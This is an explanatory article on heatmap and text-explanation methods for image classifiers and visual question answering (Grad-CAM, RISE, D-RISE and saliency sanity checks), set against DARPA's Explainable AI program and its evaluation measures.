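# Visual and textual explanations for image classifiers and visual question answering, 2016 to 2021

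## What the systems did and what DARPA asked of their explanations

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Networks that classify images or perform VQA learn millions of numerical weights from examples, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those weights. Explanations are pictures, sentences or structured records that accompany the output and offer a person a reason for it. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers developed methods that produce heatmaps, which mark each region of an image by its computed importance for an output. They also developed methods that write out reasons or label the parts and concepts in an image, and designed networks that answer in separate steps people can inspect.

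The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense's research agency, provided much of the money through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program. DARPA formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. David Gunning managed it, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory led its evaluation. Their summer 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterize their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. The last requirement is the most demanding, because an explanation of one image must also help the user predict how the system will handle the next.

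### How the networks compute an answer

A visual question answering system might be given a photograph of two trucks parked back to back in a yard, with a worker passing a crate from one to the other, and asked, "What are the trucks doing?"

A convolutional neural network, the standard image classifier of the period, receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds the products and typically sets a negative total to zero. The resulting grid of totals, called a feature map, has high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial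 Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update, depicts a progression from simple shapes in the first layer to abstract concepts in the last. One late feature map might have high values over wheels and another over the edges of boxes. Late maps are coarse, often 14 cells by 14 for the whole photograph, so each cell represents a patch of pixels.

The final layers turn the maps into one number for each class, the class score yᶜ. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(yᶜ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If the only classes are "truck", "bus" and "crane", and the photograph's scores for them are 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

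Many heatmap methods start from a gradient. If Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, the gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is the rate at which the score for class c changes as that value changes. If the gradient of the truck score is 0.5 at a cell over a wheel, raising the value there by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Training already uses derivatives of this kind to adjust the weights, so an explanation method can get them with little extra computation. Estimates made this way are reliable only for very small changes. Blacking out the whole wheel is a large change, and the score may fall by much more or much less than the estimate.

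A recurrent network writes a sentence one word at a time. It keeps a vector of numbers, its state, and updates it after every word: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, wₜ₋₁, x), where hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, wₜ₋₁ is the previous word and x is a numerical description of the image from the convolutional network. From hₜ it computes a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and the selected word becomes part of the next input. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes a typical pairing, in which a convolutional network called VGG feeds a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what the state retains. Training raises the probability of each next word in sentences that people wrote. After "two trucks are", the word "parked" may become likely simply because people often write it there, so a fluent sentence is weak evidence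 that the network relied much on the image.

A VQA model has to combine an image with a question. One common design encodes the question as a vector q and the image as a vector vᵢ for each region i. A small network computes a relevance score sᵢ from vᵢ and q, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The model then forms the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, joins it with q and computes a score for each answer on a fixed list. Suppose the image has three regions, and the crate gets a relevance score of 2, the trucks 1 and the ground 0. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map is a picture of these weights, which the network assigns while computing its output. It shows how much of each region went into the sum, but not how the later layers used it. For example, the crate could raise the scores for "loading" and "unloading" equally,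 and something on the ground, with a weight of only 0.09, might decide between them.

### True of the image, false of the model

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, a paper on naming bird species, Hendricks, Akata, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) distinguished two kinds of explanation. A justification is a sentence saying what visible evidence fits the output, whether or not the network used that evidence. For example, "They are loading, because a worker is passing a crate between them" is a justification. An introspective explanation is presented as an account of how the network reached its output, and might list the regions with the largest attention weights. Hendricks and colleagues worked on justifications because people without detailed knowledge of computer vision may find them more useful. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (2021) also says that people do not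 understand introspective systems well, and concludes that real settings call for both kinds of explanation.

A post hoc explanation is produced after a model has computed the output being explained. A gradient heatmap is post hoc and introspective, while a sentence from a second network is usually post hoc and a justification. The program used these terms more loosely. Gunning and Aha credit the Berkeley team with "post hoc" and "introspective" explanations as though these were alternatives.

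An explanation is plausible if it seems right to a person, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output. A plausible explanation can be completely unfaithful. Suppose nearly all the training photographs with the answer "loading" came from freight yards with yellow lines on the ground, and the VQA model learned to rely on the lines. Given the photograph of the two trucks, it answers "loading". A second network, trained on reasons that people wrote, adds "because a worker is passing a crate between them". Anyone checking that sentence against the photograph would accept it because it describes the scene correctly, even though the model relied on the lines.

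Covering the worker and the crate leaves the answer at "loading". Restoring them and painting out the yellow lines changes it to "parking". The sentence described the scene correctly but misreported what the model relied on. Covering the crate is a perturbation test, which removes or changes the input regions an explanation marks and measures how the output changes. A grey patch can also disturb the output by itself, because it makes the picture unlike anything in the training set. When the next photograph shows two empty trucks parked across yellow lines, the model again answers "loading", and a user who believed the sentence had no warning of the error.

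A heatmap that highlighted the yellow lines would have been faithful here, but many people would have judged it a bad explanation. Calling an explanation introspective doesn't show that it is faithful, since the label describes only what the explanation is supposed to do. In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) offered both kinds, calling their text a justification and their attention map introspective. Whether the map is introspective needs testing as much as any sentence does, for the reason already given about attention weights.

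### The analyst's problem and the eight teams

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set out two challenge areas. One was autonomy, in which an operator decides when to rely on a simulated autonomous system such as a drone. The other was data analytics, in which an intelligence analyst reviews items that an algorithm has flagged in large collections of video, images and other records, and decides which to pursue and which to report as evidence. According to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA chose these areas because they paired two main branches of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), with two operational needs of the Defense Department.

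The analyst's algorithms raise false alarms, their accuracy drifts as the data change, and each flagged item takes time to weigh against the hypotheses under study. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, illustrated the task with a scene captioned "Two trucks performing a loading activity". DARPA wanted problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone. It told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the intended user knew the subject matter but not machine learning.

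Eleven teams built systems. Eight worked on data analytics, and three of those eight (Berkeley, Charles River Analytics and UCLA) also worked on autonomy. The table follows the account by Gunning and Aha.

| Team and partners | Approach | First-phase material in data analytics |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, with Boston University, Amsterdam and Kitware | Extra networks that produce explanations afterwards; question answering by explicit modules | Questions and activities with written reasons (VQA-X, ACT-X), xView images, video moments |
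| Charles River Analytics, with Massachusetts and Brown | A causal model, learned by adding and removing concepts inside a trained network | Pedestrian detection, activity recognition |
| UCLA, with Oregon State and Michigan State | Graphs that break a scene into parts, times and causes, with explanation by dialogue | Events across a network of video cameras |
| SRI International, with Toronto, Guelph and UC San Diego | Attention-based networks that give a written justification and show visual evidence | Questions about images and films |
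| Raytheon BBN, with Georgia Tech, MIT and UT Austin | Concept labels for single neurons, heatmaps, similar training cases, reasons against other answers | Questions about images, later video |
| UT Dallas, with UCLA, Texas A&M and IIT Delhi | Probabilistic logic models that a user can inspect and correct | Activities in laboratory and cooking videos with text |
| Texas A&M, with Washington State | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | ImageNet photographs, social media, news |
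| Rutgers | A small set of training examples chosen to teach a person the model's inference | Images, text, VQA, film events |

Most of this material came from public research datasets and differed from the files an analyst would work with. DARPA had allowed for that, because the first-phase problems did not have to concern defence.

The call gave three examples of strategies a team might try. All three addressed a supposed trade-off in which the most accurate methods, especially deep networks, are the hardest to explain. DARPA drew this trade-off in a chart it labelled "notional", so the chart showed an expectation rather than measured results.

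Deep explanation changes a deep network so that it learns more explainable features, or adds a component that generates explanations. Gunning's 2017 update places Berkeley, SRI and Raytheon BBN in this category. The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces or supplements the deep network with something more structured, such as UCLA's graphs or UT Dallas's logic models. In model induction, researchers experiment on a finished model from the outside and infer a simpler one that approximates its behaviour. Rutgers fell under model induction, and Charles River fell under both model induction and deep explanation.

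The strategies carry different risks for faithfulness. A structured model can supply its own steps as the explanation, provided those steps determine the answer. An induced model only approximates the original, so it misleads wherever the two behave differently. When a second network writes the reasons, there may be nothing that makes them match how the first network reached its answer. DARPA's call even suggested that developers might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

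### Measures, experiments and a change of plan

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can settle how good an explanation is, because its effectiveness depends on what it does for a user. Besides the accuracy of the model itself, they list five measures of explanation effectiveness:

- Explanation goodness: how the explanation's features compare with criteria fixed beforehand.
- Explanation satisfaction: the user's own rating of its completeness, usefulness and accuracy.
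- Mental model understanding: how well the user understands the system and can predict its decisions in new situations.
- User task performance: how well the user does the job that the system supports.
- Appropriate trust and reliance: whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to.

An earlier version of the list, in Gunning's slides for bidders, did not include goodness and ended with correctability, the user's ability to identify and correct the system's errors. Gunning marked correctability as extra credit, and DARPA acknowledged in the call that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning techniques at the time.

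None of the five measures directly compares an explanation with the computation it describes. Users could give the false sentence about the crate a higher satisfaction rating than the true heatmap of the yellow lines. The mental model measure comes closest, since it includes how well a person can predict a model's output or errors. But a person may predict that the model will answer "loading" just by seeing that the trucks are loading, so only images the model gets wrong can show whether the person understands the model or just the scene.

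The framework specified four experimental conditions. Users worked with the XAI system without explanations, with an explanation of every recommendation, or with partial explanations that left out some features. In the control condition, they used a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and the partial condition helps to show which feature produced it. The control condition matters because, if designers gave up accuracy to make a model explainable, its users might do better with explanations than without them but still do worse than people using the control system.

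The program began in May 2017 with an 18-month phase in which each team worked on its own test problems. A 30-month second phase was to follow. In its 2016 call, DARPA titled that phase "Comparative Evaluations" and said the government evaluator would define common problems, partly to avoid tailoring a problem to every project. That was still the plan in November 2017, when Gunning listed VQA and activity recognition among the candidate problems. By 2019 the plan had changed. Gunning and Aha labeled the second phase "Government Evaluations" in their published schedule and wrote that the system developers and the evaluator select the problems. For example, Charles River's final user study paired people with AI helpers in a custom StarCraft II game, as *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) recounts.

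Without the common problems, the methods could no longer be ranked against one another. If one team's explanations raise performance on one task and another team's fail to do so on a second, the difference may come from the task, the participants or the accuracy of the model as easily as from the explanations. The four conditions still support comparisons within a single study.

Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides from DARPA near the program's end, counts about 12,700 participants across both challenge areas. About 10,800 completed a study on their own without active monitoring, for instance on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 took part under a research team's guidance. Human evaluation is rare in the field: *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only about 0.7 percent of papers include any. The program's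 participants did not necessarily resemble the user DARPA had in mind, however. The agency had planned to recruit people of average expertise in the problem domain for the second phase. A crowd worker meets that standard when the task is to say what two trucks are doing in a photograph, but probably not when it is to weigh a flagged video against an intelligence hypothesis.

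## Heatmaps of an image classifier: Grad-CAM and RISE

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) make heatmaps for image classifiers. Each takes one image and one class, such as "truck", and marks the regions that support the network's score for that class. Grad-CAM computes the map from gradients and feature maps inside the network. RISE uses only inputs and outputs, covering random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the class probability each time. Both methods are post hoc and introspective.

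*Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, appeared seven months before the XAI program began. The 2017 conference paper lists other funders, and only a later, longer version lists an XAI grant. The program partly funded *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko at Boston University, a partner in the Berkeley team.

### From gradients to a heatmap

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there respond to things like object parts and still keep their positions in the image, which the fully connected layers after them lose. The computation has four steps:

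1. Run the image through the network, keeping the feature maps Aᵏ and the class score yᶜ from before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at every cell of every map, and average it over the Z cells of each map. The average is the map's weight for class c: wᶜₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero.

Steps 3 and 4 together give the heatmap:

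Lᶜ = max(0, Σₖ wᶜₖ Aᵏ)

Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. Suppose the last layer has only two maps, each 2 × 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Heatmap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

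The averaging in step 2 is an approximation. The weight of −0.2 for map 2 could come from gradients of −0.1 in three cells and −0.5 in the top right, the only cell where the map has a value above zero. Multiplying that value by its own gradient gives −1.5, while Grad-CAM multiplies it by the average gradient and gets −0.6. The averaging loses nothing in networks that average each final map and add up the averages, with one learned weight per map, to get the class score, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient. An older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), works only on these networks, and Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's weights for them equal CAM's up to a constant. Most networks of the period had further layers between the final maps and the class score. To use CAM on them, researchers had to change the design and retrain, which lowered the VGG-16 network's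 classification accuracy by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM works on the unmodified network, in one forward pass and a partial backward pass.

### What the map hides

The Grad-CAM heatmap is as coarse as the late feature maps. For VGG-16 and a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the smooth colouring comes from interpolation. A bright patch can show where a cat is, but not whether the network relied on the stripes, the ears or the outline in classifying the cat as a "tiger cat" rather than another kind. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones along the way. Guided Backpropagation alone gives sharp pictures, but they look nearly the same for "cat" and for "dog". The product, Guided Grad-CAM, is sharp and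 differs between classes.

Setting negative values to zero hides evidence against the class. In the worked example, the top-right cell lowers the score and the bottom-left cell has no effect, but both become zero. Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by saying that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the image. They also tested it by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing the box with the labelled object. Keeping the negative values raised the error from 59.65 to 74.98 percent. This is a good reason to drop them when the aim is to find the object, but a weaker one when the aim is to report what moved the score, because evidence against a class also moves the score.

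Reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the steps recovers the hidden part. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting map a counterfactual explanation. It shows the regions whose removal would raise the score. In the example, the map is zero everywhere except the top right, where it is 0.6.

Rescaling a heatmap for display also hides the strength of the evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to people, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog, which they count as robustness. But a user who saw only that map could not tell that the network had given "boxer" almost no probability.

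### Do the maps help people?

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, both using the sharpened Guided Grad-CAM visualizations. In the first, 43 workers saw visualizations of images that contained exactly two kinds of object, and said which of the two each visualization depicted. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four visualization methods, with nine ratings per visualization. Workers chose correctly 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would score 50 percent, so Guided Grad-CAM's gain over Guided Backpropagation looks larger than its gain over guessing.

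In the second study, 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, VGG-16 had a mean average precision (a measure of classification accuracy) of 79.09 and AlexNet 69.20. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers couldn't tell from the predictions which was better. Workers rated VGG-16's reliability relative to AlexNet's from −2 (clearly less reliable) to +2 (clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

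So people identified the better network from the explanations alone, which is relevant to DARPA's measure of appropriate trust. But because the study compared only two networks, it can't show whether people preferred the more accurate network or the maps that seemed right. Testing this would require an inaccurate network with convincing maps. The study also didn't ask the workers to predict which images either network would get wrong.

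Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the network's behaviour. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and calculated the rank correlation between those changes and each heatmap. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the patches identically, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, CAM 0.208 and Guided Backpropagation 0.168. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, and it does better than the other two on this measure, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and the heatmap misses much of the effect of covering a patch.

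### A biased classifier and a question about a fire hydrant

The best evidence that Grad-CAM is useful in practice comes from a classifier with a flaw that its validation images did not reveal. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It scored well on other images from the same search, but only 82 percent on a test set in which both classes were gender-balanced. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. A count of the training images then showed that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the size of each class the same, and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

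The maps pointed the researchers to the right part of the image, but a bright patch over a face doesn't show that gender was the cause. They inferred that from the errors, which included female doctors classified as nurses and male nurses classified as doctors. They might have found the gender imbalance by counting the images first, and no second team tried to find it without heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

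Applying Grad-CAM to VQA takes almost no extra work, because the score of an answer, typically one of about 1,000, replaces the score of a class. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" marked the body, the map for "yellow" marked the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. In another example, a model answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, although the map did not mark the ball. The researchers attribute that answer to context.

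Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on this kind of model, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the effect of covering patches, against 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. The maps' correlation with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136, over 1,374 pairs of question and image. This low figure doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful to the model, since a model need not use the regions that people use. A more serious limit is that the map covers only the image. If a model answers "tennis ball" mainly because the question contains the word "hitting", rescaling will still produce bright regions, and the map won't show how much the wording contributed.

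### RISE: thousands of masked copies

Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, which a company selling a classifier may not provide. RISE treats the classifier as a black box f that takes an image and returns a probability for the class. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the average probability over all masked copies of the image I in which that pixel stays visible:

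S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

M is a random mask with a 1 where it keeps a pixel and a 0 where it blacks one out, and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. Nobody can run every possible mask, so RISE estimates the average from N random ones:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 if the masks keep half the image. The heatmap is a weighted average of the masks, with each mask weighted in proportion to the probability that the classifier assigns to its masked copy of the image.

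If the photograph of the two trucks is divided into just two regions, the worker with the crate and the yellow lines on the ground, there are four possible masks. The classifier might give "loading" a probability of 0.9 with both regions visible, 0.8 with only the lines, 0.2 with only the worker and 0.1 with neither. The lines would then score (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, and the worker would score (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. The average over all four masks is 0.5, so a score of 0.55 means that the worker hardly matters. RISE values have no natural zero, so only the differences between regions are meaningful.

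Masking every pixel independently would require an enormous number of samples, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that slight pixel changes can also greatly alter a network's output. They therefore draw masks on a 7-by-7 grid, keep each cell with probability 0.5, smoothly enlarge the grid to slightly larger than the image, and crop it at a random offset. The enlarged masks have soft edges with values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing (2020)*, which presents a common framework for methods that withhold parts of the input, notes that RISE's value for a pixel exactly equals the average prediction with that pixel included, but only if one ignores the soft edges.

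In one example, the network ResNet50 mistakenly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data.

### Deletion, insertion and the reported scores

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that an explanation should not be tested by comparing its heatmap with an object's outline. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful heatmap should mark the road, but doing so would lower its score on such a test. They propose two perturbation tests that need no human labels.

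Deletion blacks out pixels in order of their heatmap values, highest first, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the heatmap is good, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good heatmap then gives an early rise in probability, so a larger area is better.

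The comparison on ImageNet photographs included two other black-box methods. One slides a square over the image and records how the classifier's output changes at each position. The other, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), divides the image into patches of similar pixels, covers random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the patches left visible.

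| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

RISE came first in every column. Its lead was small on deletion and clearer on insertion, and repeating it with new random masks changed its scores very little. The comparison was slightly uneven, because RISE used 8,000 masked copies per image for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, while LIME used its default of 1,000. Deletion also favors methods that, like RISE, rank pixels by how much blacking them out changes the probability, since the test measures the same effect. Insertion is more independent because it replaces pixels with blur, which RISE never does, so RISE's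 larger lead there is better evidence for the method.

Petsiuk and colleagues had mixed results on the outline-based test they had criticised, which checks whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the labelled object. For VGG16, RISE beat all the compared methods that use the network's internals, but Grad-CAM was not among them. Its accuracy on PASCAL VOC was 87.33 percent, against 80.00 for the next best method. For ResNet50, RISE came slightly behind CAM, with 88.94 percent against 90.60.

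RISE needs thousands of runs of the classifier to make one heatmap, while Grad-CAM needs about one. Its heatmaps also contain random noise because the number of masks is limited. Petsiuk and colleagues show failures in which RISE marked the important features but left bright speckles over the background.

### D-RISE and object detectors

A classifier gives one list of probabilities for the whole image, but an object detector draws boxes and labels each one, so an explanation has to cover both the position and the label of each box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) extended RISE to object detectors as D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, again with partial funding from the XAI program.

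The masks stay the same, but the weight of each mask changes. A detector proposes many boxes for every masked copy, and D-RISE compares each proposal j with the target box t, the one to be explained:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities, and Oⱼ is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. D-RISE omits this term for detectors that don't compute it. The three factors are multiplied, so one low value makes the similarity low. For example, values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.36. The highest similarity among the proposals becomes the mask's weight.

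A user can also draw the target box around an object that the detector missed and get a map of the regions that contribute to detecting it. Gradient methods have no score to start from in that case.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the maps to study two common detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Important regions often lay outside the box that the detector drew around an object. Ski poles helped in detecting skis, and a tap helped in locating a sink. Inside the box, a cat's face mattered more than its body. The box therefore doesn't show exactly which parts of the image the detector used. With 5,000 masks, a map took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow for live use.

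### Images unlike any the network was trained on

RISE, the deletion and insertion metrics, and Grad-CAM's patch-covering test all rely on the classifier's outputs for images with parts hidden, which are unlike the photographs it was trained on. If a mask hides a crate and the class probability falls, the cause may be the missing crate or the dark blob left by the mask.

A mask can also create evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of restoring pixels to a plain grey canvas. If the restored region is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) contains an extreme case. The paper uses optimization to search for the parts of an image that support a chosen class. Given a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and the class "limousine", the procedure found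 a faint pattern that VGG16 classified as a limousine.

RISE is less exposed to this than a method that searches for the most effective mask. It averages over thousands of random masks, so a chance artefact in one of them has little effect on the map. An effect common to all masks, such as general darkness, raises or lowers every pixel's value equally and leaves the map's pattern unchanged. But averaging can't remove an artefact that depends on which region is visible, such as an oval that appears whenever the masks expose a particular corner.

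One remedy is to replace the missing pixels less abruptly, for example with blur, which avoids hard edges. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because it reduced spurious evidence. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring removes too little. Wagner and colleagues also prefer a constant colour, because it carries little information and leaves the network's prediction close to undecided. Other researchers fill the gap with a generative model. This produces a more natural picture but takes more computation, and the explanation then depends partly on what the model generates.

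Soft, coarse masks like those of RISE also make false evidence less likely, but they show less detail. To keep the detail, Wagner and colleagues did not let any neuron respond more strongly to the altered image than to the original during their search, so the altered image can't introduce features that were absent before. With this rule, the procedure could no longer produce the limousine. However, the rule filters gradients, so black-box methods can't use it. Researchers have also retrained networks on masked images so that such images resemble the training data, but the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain.

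Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it uses only the original photograph. But gradients measure the effect of very small changes, so the map may not show whether removing a region would change the answer. RISE measures the effect of large changes directly, but on masked images that the network was never trained to handle. I expect a region that both methods mark to be a safer guide than a region that only one marks, though their agreement doesn't show whether the regions they both leave out matter.

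### Use and standing since 2023

Both methods remain in use, and methods derived from RISE have been used to explain detectors. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied several explanation methods to a detector that marks nodules in medical images. In one case the detector drew two boxes, although only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE gave a separate map for each box, which a doctor would need to find out why the second box appeared, while the other methods marked both regions at once.

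*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compared LIME, RISE, D-RISE and D-MFPP (a detector version of another masking method) for industrial use. It notes that LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors, but they mainly explain the label and cannot account for the box's position.

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, rates RISE highly because it works with any vision model and needs no access to the internals. The review also credits RISE's soft masks with smooth, "noise-free" maps that agree better with human explanations. "Noise-free" is too generous, since Petsiuk and colleagues themselves published failures with speckled maps. Agreement with human explanations is a matter of plausibility, which they deliberately set aside when they designed the deletion and insertion metrics.

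Grad-CAM's influence is better documented than its reliability. In March 2026, the ranking service Paper Digest listed the paper by Selvaraju and colleagues as the third most influential from the 2017 International Conference on Computer Vision. However, Wagner and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that Grad-CAM-type maps are poorly suited to fine detail and colour and are not guaranteed to be faithful.

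## Experiments that tested whether heatmaps depend on the model

The deletion, insertion and patch-covering tests change only the image. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers working mostly at Google Brain, outside the XAI program, also tested heatmaps by changing the network. If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights, it contains no information about what the network learned.

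### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). In the first, they replaced the weights in a trained network's layer nearest the output with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap for the same image. They then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest trained.

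The second test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has only memorised its training set, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't show what a network learned about how images relate to labels.

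The plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels and Grad-CAM's heatmap both changed when layers were randomized and when the model was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which is built on it, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random. After training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

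These failures weaken some of the evidence for Grad-CAM, because both Mechanical Turk studies by Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM pictures. The workers who rated VGG-16 above AlexNet may have responded partly to differences in architecture rather than to what the networks had learned.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how change is measured. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation had about the same SSIM as those of the two methods that failed.

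Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, but the signs of the values were scrambled. The rank correlation between the original and randomised signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline came from the multiplication by the image, so a person looking at the map could easily mistake it for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

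### How a random network draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues explain the failures by comparison with an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. They analyse a single-layer network that slides one filter over the image, sets negative totals to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that fall on it, counting only the filter positions whose total is positive. In a uniform area, the same positions count for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some positions start or stop counting, so the gradient changes.

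A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. Suppose the pixels have the value 1 up to some point and 5 after it, and the filter is three pixels wide. The table gives the gradients for two arbitrary filters.

| Filter weights | Earlier pixels | Second-last 1 | Last 1 | First 5 | Second 5 | Later pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

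The same four pixels stand out in both rows, although neither filter has learned anything. In a deep network with random weights, the plain gradient looks like noise, so it passes the test. Adebayo and colleagues, citing earlier theoretical work, note that Guided Backpropagation seems to recover part of the input image. Its heatmap for the two trucks in the yard would show their outlines whether or not the network had learned to recognise loading.

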